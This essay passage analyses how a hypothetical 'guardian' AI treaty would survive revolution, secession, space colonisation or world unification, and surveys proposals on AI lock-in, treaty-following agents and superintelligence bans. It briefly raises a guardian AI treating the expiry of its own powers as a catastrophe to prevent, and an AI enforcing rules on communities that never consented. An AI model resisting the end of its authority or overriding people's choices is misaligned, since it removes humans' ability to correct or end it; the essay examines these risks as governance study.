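Some states have also written more ordinary AI treaties. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement,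 according to Cao and Sun (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The organization's stated aims are cooperation and help for developing countries, and don't include authority over its members.

Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Russia is the continuing state of the Soviet Union, and the other four had to deal with the treaties of a former ruler or parent state when they became independent. Private drafters have gone further than governments, but the *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes a ban on superintelligence, not a plan to put one in charge.

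### An imaginary agreement

Suppose that 185 of the 193 members of the United Nations join a guardian agreement, which covers their territory and everything under their control in space. It has no withdrawal clause. Each member takes on four commitments:

- It will not engineer plagues or build AI systems that could escape human control.
- It will host some of the guardian's sensors and computers at agreed sites.
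- It will obey the guardian's orders to stop a dangerous project, and let the guardian step in if it does not.
- It will belong to the organisation that oversees the guardian, with a vote and yearly dues.

No court or government has had to apply the law of succession to an agreement like this, so the answers in the table are inferences from the rules for other treaties and from what states have done under them.

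| Event | Rule | Likely result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution in a member state | The state is the same, so there is no succession | Still bound | High |
| Secession from a member | Article 34 of the 1978 Convention continues treaties, but Article 4 puts the organisation's membership rules first | The old state stays bound. The new one is probably outside until it joins | Medium |
| Dissolution of a member | The same articles, with no continuing state | Each successor is probably outside until it joins | Medium |
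| Union of two members | Article 31 continues the treaties of both | Bound throughout, as one member | High |
| Independence of a dependent territory | The clean slate rule in Article 16 | Not bound unless it joins | High |
| Independence of a settlement beyond Earth | No rule written for the case. Article 16 is the closest | Not bound, if other states accept that it is a state | Low |
| A world state replaces every party | A treaty needs at least two parties | The treaty ends, though its rules may survive as domestic law | Medium, because there is no precedent |

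### Revolutions and unions

A revolution would not release a member from the agreement, even if its people had rebelled to get rid of the guardian. The new government's best argument would be that the old one had joined improperly. Under Article 46 of the 1969 Convention, a state can disown its consent if giving it plainly broke a fundamental rule of the state's own law on making treaties. A president might well have broken such a rule by putting the country under the guardian without a referendum that the constitution required. The new government would have to object promptly, because a state that knows of the defect but goes along with the treaty loses the right to complain.

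Without an exit clause, the new government would have to argue for an implied right to withdraw, which would be difficult if the parties had left the clause out on purpose.

A merger of two members is an easier case. The agreement already applied in both, so it covers the whole new state from the first day, and the only real change is that two votes become one. When Egypt and Syria united in 1958, the United Nations treated them as a single member without requiring a new application. When Syria left the union in 1961, it took back its old seat, also without applying. Pakistan had to apply in 1947, but unlike Syria it had never been a member in its own right.

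### Secession and dissolution

If a province with one of the guardian's sensor stations and several biology laboratories left a member state, the new state would normally have to apply to join the organisation that the agreement creates. Article 34 would otherwise keep the agreement in force there, but Article 4 gives precedence to the organisation's membership rules.

The organisation's lawyers could reply that Article 4 protects only the organisation's own rules, and that the rest of the treaty continues under Article 34. The new state would then have to obey the guardian without a vote in the body that oversees it. A court would probably resist this reading, because the members accepted the duties and the vote as one bargain. Even the International Labour Organization, which worked hardest to keep old commitments in force, asked each new member to acknowledge them. The new state would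 also dispute that Article 34 binds it, since it is doubtful that the article reflects customary international law.

The sensor station raises a separate problem because the 1978 Convention covers only treaties between states, and an international organisation usually signs its own agreement with a country that hosts its equipment. Under Article 3, the Convention's rules can still apply to such an agreement if general international law already requires it. But it is unclear what general law requires even for treaties between states, so the new state could plausibly tell the organisation that its lease had ended.

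Many breakaway regions never gain recognition as states from other governments. Transnistria has run its own affairs since the early 1990s, but no member of the United Nations recognises it, and it is still legally part of Moldova. If Moldova joined the guardian agreement, the agreement would also cover Transnistria, although Moldova's government could not give inspectors access to a laboratory there.

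When a member dissolves, each successor faces the same questions, and no old state remains as a member. How long a successor stayed outside the agreement would depend largely on politics. The Czech Republic and Slovakia became states on 1 January 1993 and joined the United Nations on 19 January. Serbia and Montenegro, which refused for years to apply, stayed out until 2000. A gap of eighteen days would hardly matter to a guardian agreement, but a gap of eight years could matter a great deal if the successor had good laboratories and a government that wanted to use them.

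### A dependent territory

If Britain applied the agreement to Bermuda and Bermuda later became independent, the clean slate rule would free Bermuda from the agreement more clearly than in any of the other cases, even though the agreement is meant for the whole world.

Bermuda could still choose to stay, though the organisation might have to admit it first. While it waited, it could apply the agreement provisionally with any members that consented. Under Article 29, it could end provisional application either by giving notice, normally twelve months, or by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application would therefore not bind it permanently, even though full members cannot leave the agreement.

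### A settlement beyond Earth

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets no state claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. Instead, Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel, even on another world.

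A town on Mars built by a company from a member state would at first be subject to the guardian agreement, because the agreement covers what its members control in space. Suppose two generations later the town has 20,000 people and declares independence.

A space settlement that declared independence would first have to show that it was a state. A state needs territory, and the ban on claiming land in space is so widely accepted that many jurists regard it as customary law. If they are right, it would bind the settlers even though they never joined the Outer Space Treaty. They could instead claim only their buildings as territory, but a court in Cologne rejected a similar claim in 1978. A man argued that he had become a citizen of Sealand, a disused wartime platform off the English coast, and the court ruled that a man-made structure is not state territory. If governments took the same view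 of the settlement, its home state would remain responsible for it and the guardian agreement would still apply.

Governments might accept the town's independence anyway. It would then be unclear which rule of succession applies. The Outer Space Treaty forbids the town from being part of its home state's territory, so it would not have seceded in the ordinary sense. But Article 15 of the 1978 Convention also mentions territory for whose international relations a state is responsible, "not being part of the territory of that State". The drafters had colonies and trust territories in mind, but the description fits the town well. On this reading, the town would get the clean slate of a former dependency.

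The reasons for the clean slate fit the settlers much less well, because nobody conquered them and their grandparents chose to go. Those grandparents may also have voted in the elections of the state that joined the agreement. A lawyer for the members could argue that the settlers are much more like a seceding province.

There may also have been no succession, if the home state was responsible only for people and machines, not for territory. The town would then be an ordinary outsider, with no duty under the agreement and no special right to join. Two of these three approaches release the town, and the third depends on Article 34, whose legal standing is doubtful.

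A settlement might have sections registered by different states. If it counted as a former dependency, it would fall under Article 30, which covers new states formed from several territories. A treaty that such a state takes up normally applies to all of its territory, even if the treaty previously covered only some parts. But the settlement would first have to choose to take up the treaty.

By Bostrom's definition, even a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. The members of a guardian agreement would therefore have good reason to resolve whether a settlement will be bound before they let it become independent. The settlement itself would have to accept the guardian agreement, as Guyana accepted its frontier agreement, because a devolution agreement with its home state would not be enough.

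### A world state

Suppose instead that every country on Earth merges into one. Article 31 keeps treaties in force when states unite, but it is written for cases where a party outside the union can still hold the new state to them. If one state replaces every party to the guardian agreement, it owes the agreement's duties only to itself. In private law, a debtor who inherits from the creditor similarly ends up owing the debt to himself.

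The world state could end the treaty whenever it liked, because it would be the only party left. This would be true even if the treaty survived because it protects humanity and not just its parties, as could be argued. The guardian might keep its powers, but only if the world state's own constitution or laws gave them to it.

The members of the European Union have handed over many powers but are still separate states with their own treaties. If a world federation were a looser union like that, there would be no succession and the agreement would continue as before.

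### Could the guardian's sites carry the agreement with them?

The members would look for a way to close these gaps by binding new states without their consent. They might argue that the agreement is a territorial regime that benefits all states.

This argument works best for fixed monitoring sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, provides for 321 stations to detect nuclear explosions, and its protocol gives coordinates for nearly all of them. A duty to leave such a station in place restricts a particular piece of land for the benefit of every state, as the ban on fortifying the Åland Islands does. A data centre is a weaker example because its owner can move it.

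Some sites might also house drones or other weapons so that the guardian could act quickly. A new state would call these sites foreign military bases, which Article 12 excludes. The organisation would answer that no foreign army owns the equipment. The new state has the better argument, because armed drones could draw their host into other people's conflicts no matter who owned them.

The members might then cite the International Court of Justice's ruling on the Danube dams, which held Slovakia to a whole treaty because an important part of it was territorial. But the dams and canals were the purpose of that treaty, whereas the guardian's sensors would only be a means of enforcing rules about what people do in laboratories, wherever those are. It would be strange if a country had to obey the guardian because it had one seismometer, while a neighbour without one did not.

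### Could the agreement become general law?

The agreement's bans might become customary international law, which would bind every new state. With 185 states in the agreement, the best evidence of custom would be how the eight states outside it behaved. If those eight also refrained from engineering plagues, and said the law required this, the case for custom would be fairly good, and that ban might in time become a peremptory norm.

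The ban on dangerous AI would be harder to establish as custom. Most people can recognise an engineered plague, but whether an AI system is dangerous may depend on technical limits that someone has to keep revising. The draft that MIRI summarises, for example, prohibits training above a set amount of computing and lets a technical body update most definitions. A limit that a committee can change at short notice is unlikely to become custom. The more the agreement let the guardian decide what was forbidden, the less of the ban would bind states outside the agreement.

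The duty to obey the guardian is unlikely to become custom. A state can follow a ban without belonging to anything and knows in advance what it has to avoid, whereas a duty of obedience covers whatever one particular body decides later. The same difference decided Congo's case against Rwanda under the Genocide Convention. If the eight outsiders obeyed the guardian because it was too powerful to resist, their conduct would not be evidence that they thought the law required it.

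The Security Council offers a more practical way to reach states outside the agreement. Members of the United Nations agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups, including states that had not joined the treaties on those weapons. In 2005 it ordered Sudan to cooperate with the International Criminal Court, whose treaty Sudan had never ratified. The Council could order all states to cooperate with the guardian, and a new state would be bound by that order when it joined the United Nations.

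This still depends on consent, because the new state has to accept the Charter first. The order would also be less secure than the agreement, because any permanent member could veto it and the Council could later cancel it. It is also unclear whether the Council may hand over its judgment to an AI indefinitely. Given the American position in September, the matter will probably not come up soon.

### Could membership be the price of recognition?

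The members could also refuse to recognise any new state that did not join. Of these methods, only this one could bind a new state to the whole agreement, including the duty to obey, because the state would sign it. The European Community set conditions for recognising the Yugoslav republics in 1991, and 185 governments acting together would have far more leverage than its twelve members did.

Recognition gives members only limited leverage, though. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 provides that a state exists politically whether or not others recognise it. A new state that refused to join could therefore exist with no duties under the agreement, although it might have few embassies and no air routes. Under the same convention, recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable". If members recognised a state in return for a promise to join, they could not easily withdraw recognition if it changed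 its mind, so they would do better to insist that it ratify first.

Most new states need trade, loans and a seat at the United Nations, so they would probably sign the agreement. A town on Mars that could feed itself and make its own spare parts would need much less from the members, and might not care whether they recognised it as a state.

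## What would legal release be worth if the guardian enforces the agreement?

The clean slate rule helps a new state only if the state can act on it. When Tanganyika let Britain's treaties lapse, its officials simply stopped applying them. Suppose Bermuda becomes independent, declines the guardian agreement and licenses a laboratory that the agreement forbids. If the guardian cuts off the laboratory's power anyway, the laboratory cannot operate, even if the agreement does not legally bind Bermuda.

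States have enforced disputed treaties against weaker states before, as the United States has done with Cuba over Guantánamo Bay. But human enforcement tends to weaken because governments change, budgets shrink and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. A state that wants out of a treaty can wait for that to happen, but a guardian AI's enforcement might never weaken.

Legal release would still have some value. Bermuda would owe no dues, and it could demand compensation for the laboratory and ask other governments for support. But its practical freedom would depend on how the designers had told the guardian to treat states outside the agreement.

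### Could AI make an agreement permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could keep an institution faithfully pursuing a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. One of their examples of a lasting goal is banning certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a guardian's job.

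Their argument has three steps, the first of which is that the goal would survive. Later readers of a treaty can't ask its drafters what they meant, but an institution could store an AI mind that had discussed hard cases with the founders, and restart the original whenever a new case came up. It could keep many copies and go by the majority, so the chance of random damage changing the answer would fall exponentially with the number of copies. Error-free calculation would also be feasible, since a task of *w* operations would need roughly *w* log *w* operations with the checks included.

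The institution's staff would also stay loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but the institution could use AI systems instead, reset them to a tested state as often as it liked, and have other copies supervise them.

Finally, nobody could overthrow it. Many coups succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside, and an automated army would do neither. An institution that dominated the world would also have the resources to watch rivals closely enough to stop them from arming or settling parts of space beyond its reach, so a town on Mars could not gain its freedom by moving further away.

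Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up and arm the institution. They also assume that developers can solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). They consider the second step the least certain, because an AI that keeps learning might gradually change its values. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think trillion-year stability is more likely possible than not, but say the arguments robustly support only a probability of at least 20 percent.

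The idea had little detailed support before their report. An earlier essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*, relied on it but described its own treatment as "pretty hand-wavy". The historical evidence is also mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. Removing one cause of instability may therefore add little stability, and their argument depends on AI removing nearly all of them.

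The guardian would also have to apply the agreement's terms "states" and "parties" to communities its founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the facts to several fresh copies of the original AI, in different orders, and comparing their answers. If the copies disagreed, a cautious institution would choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best one. For a guardian, that would probably mean continuing to enforce the agreement, so doubts about a new state's status would usually count against the new state.

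The same methods could also preserve a way out. The report suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few its founders approved, such as democratic votes. A guardian could then protect a new state's right to decline as reliably as it enforced the ban on plagues. Founders who left out that right would act like the trustee who signs away all of a child's later choices.

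### AI agents that follow treaties

A more modest proposal leaves each state in charge of its own AI systems. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out a government's instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty, which they call an "AI-guiding treaty". If a general told such an agent to break into a neighbour's power grid, and the treaty banned this, the agent would refuse.

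The proposal addresses several problems that a treaty on advanced AI would face. Governments dislike intrusive inspections, which can expose their secrets. They doubt that a partner who is far ahead will still share AI's benefits as promised. AI agents might also exploit loopholes in the text. If each side could verify that the other's agents obeyed the treaty, it would need to monitor less of what those agents did.

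Maas and Olasunkanmi would treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, rather than make the agent a legal person. They would do this by updating how lawyers read the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The agents could interpret the treaty under the 1969 Convention's ordinary rules, or the treaty could set special rules and create its own tribunal.

A treaty-following agent restrains only the state that uses it, whereas a guardian would police everyone. A new state could therefore, in principle, replace the agents it inherited, but it might be unable to run its hospitals, tax office or air defences without them. Ukraine was in a similar position when it inherited missiles it could not launch.

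### What should an agent do when its state dissolves?

Imagine a federation whose agents follow a treaty with a neighbouring country. The treaty bans attacks on power grids and requires both countries to exchange daily safety reports. At midnight the federation splits into an eastern and a western state. A minute later, an eastern general orders an agent to attack the neighbouring country's grid.

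The agent needs to know whether the east is still bound, and the existing rules give different answers:

- Under Article 34 of the 1978 Convention, the treaty continues automatically, so the agent should refuse.
- If the east was a dependent territory, the clean slate rule frees it, and the treaty gives the agent no reason to refuse.
- In recent practice, governments have usually negotiated over bilateral treaties like this one, which could take years.

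Better legal reasoning would not remove the conflict. The 1969 Convention's rules of interpretation help a reader work out what a treaty means, but they don't determine which states it binds after a succession. Human arbitrators have already reached opposite conclusions about whether the same Soviet treaty bound Kazakhstan. If only some governments recognised the east, the agent might also have to decide whether it was a state.

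A treaty that guides an AI therefore needs its own succession rule. One reasonable version would keep simple bans in force for two years, the period Nyerere chose for Britain's bilateral treaties. Shared tasks, such as the daily reports, would continue only if both governments confirmed them. A named human tribunal would settle disputes during the two years, after which the agents would follow whatever the new state had accepted in writing. The bans should continue at first because dropping one too early could start a war, while waiting two years for permission to attack a power grid would do a new state very little harm.

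Under Article 10 of the 1978 Convention, this rule could not bind the new state without its written acceptance, yet the agents would obey it from the start. The original parties could therefore impose an obligation in practice without the legal right to do so.

### Exit from a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans superintelligence and so creates no guardian AI, but it is still a useful comparison, because its drafters believe that a single state that breaks the ban could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text, which includes these terms:

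- **Amendment (Article XIV).** An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus. It must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. It must hold a review conference, open to all parties, every three years.
- **Withdrawal (Article XV).** The agreement has unlimited duration. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must place its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable.
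- **Enforcement (Article XII).** If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, a party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions. They may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change, and they must stop once the threat has ended. The council reviews each action.

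Enforcement covers states that never joined and states that have left. A party that withdraws therefore loses its most powerful chips and can still be attacked if it does what the agreement forbids.

A new state with a clean slate would be little better off. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A data centre that was lawful while its province belonged to a member could become unlawful when the province gained independence. The new state would have good reason to join, but it would have little say in the rules afterwards. MIRI's May 2026 summary says the council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China alone.

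The new state could reasonably object to the enforcement article. The parties promise one another not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a state outside the agreement has made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how far that right covers an attack on a danger that is not yet imminent.

Another version has almost the same terms on withdrawal and enforcement but gives new members much more influence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each party one vote in a general conference and lets any party propose amendments. A proposal needs support from a third of the parties before they formally consider it, and it takes effect only if no party rejects it. These rules are fairer to a small state, but they let one government block a change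 that everyone else considers urgent.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving, though their draft does not use them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. With such licences, a successor state's chips could fail just because nobody had decided who should renew them, even though the law of succession protects an overstretched new government from being bound by its silence.

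### A five-year agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) asks when governments should relax or end limits on AI development. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms concerned states that wanted to leave before then.

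Some of these terms are severe. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state that gives notice while in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by whether they track the real risk, whether governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly. Progress in AI safety and in society's preparedness tracks the risk better, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether it had happened.

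The recommendation combines the two. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Meanwhile, a party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

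Finke would leave out this withdrawal right if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That makes sense for the founders, who would have no outside rival to fear. But it would remove the exit just when the agreement covered nearly everyone. A new state might need an exit for a different reason, such as rejecting an authority it had never accepted.

### The case for binding deals early

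There is also an argument for making long commitments soon. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase matters equally, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000, so both prefer it. Once one side is more than about 92 percent likely to win, it no longer prefers an equal split, and that deal is no longer possible.

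A deal like this needs an enforcer, and one of the paper's suggestions closely resembles a guardian AI. The two powers would jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the agreement. Or each side could install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. The paper's outlook on whether some mix of such methods could work is "more hopeful than not". A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken their deals once they could. An AI enforcer might solve that problem, but it would enforce an unwise deal as firmly as a wise one.

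The paper proposes safeguards against this danger, mainly for deals between private people. Parties might have to pass a test showing they understood what they were giving up. Courts could cancel deals that were clearly misjudged given what people could have known at the time, and the parties could let a future AI model cancel them on similar grounds. Society could also limit how much anyone can commit, for example to 10 percent of their share of future resources.

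The paper considers a deal between states that covers only the next 20 years or so, with a promise to negotiate again. But whichever side is stronger by then can demand better terms, so both may race to be the stronger one.

The basic case for early deals is that they help everyone who makes them and hurt nobody else. This is much less convincing when later communities have to live with the result, because a new state might find that others had divided up the resources before it existed. The founders have some reason to be fair to it, since their own grandchildren might live there. A limit on what the founders can commit would protect such a community better than a test of their understanding.

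### What could an agreement offer new communities?

A right of exit is more dangerous for some rules than for others. If one state stops paying dues, the others can cover the cost, but one state that allows a laboratory to engineer a plague could endanger everybody. If every new state could reject the whole agreement, a company might sponsor an independence movement to get a place where it could do prohibited work. The table compares four ways of giving new communities more freedom.

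| Option | What a new community gains | How it could weaken the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic renewal | A regular chance to change or end the agreement | All protection could lapse at once, and states might prepare to race |
| A right to join or decline at independence | A real choice about the guardian's authority | Dangerous projects could move to states that declined |
| A narrow core of prohibitions | Freedom from every other duty | A new danger might fall outside the core |
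| A seat in amending the agreement | Influence without having to leave | A veto could block an urgent change |

The narrow core seems the best starting point. It would ban only acts by which one community could cause a global catastrophe, and it would apply whether or not the community joined, as the ban on genocide already does. A new state could then decline to host the guardian's computers, pay dues or obey its other orders.

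A ban on secret laboratories achieves little if nobody can check for them, but a duty to accept inspectors does not normally bind outsiders. A fair compromise would let the new state choose how to prove its compliance. It might admit inspectors from a neutral country or install sensors that report only violations. The guardian should also have no power to add to the core by itself, because every addition would reduce what new communities could refuse.

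Renewal would suit the guardian's wider powers better than the core. The wider powers could end after a fixed term unless members voted to continue them, while the core stayed in force during the talks. Finke's five years suits a limit on fast-changing technology, but the term here need not be the same. The guardian's designers would have to ensure it did not treat the expiry of its powers as a catastrophe to prevent.

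New members also need a vote on changes to the core, since they can't leave it. Requiring a large majority, perhaps three quarters, seems safer than either a two-country council or a rule of unanimity. One vote per state would give a member a reason to gain votes by splitting, which the United Nations worried about when Pakistan applied to join. The members could reduce this problem by also requiring that the majority represent most of the world's people.

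A community that rejected even the core would still live under rules it had never accepted. The guardian would enforce them because of the danger to other people, so it should have to prove that danger to a tribunal it does not control. In an emergency, it might have to act first and give its evidence afterwards. If the guardian closed a laboratory and the tribunal found that it had been safe, the guardian should have to let it reopen, and the agreement's members should pay for the damage.
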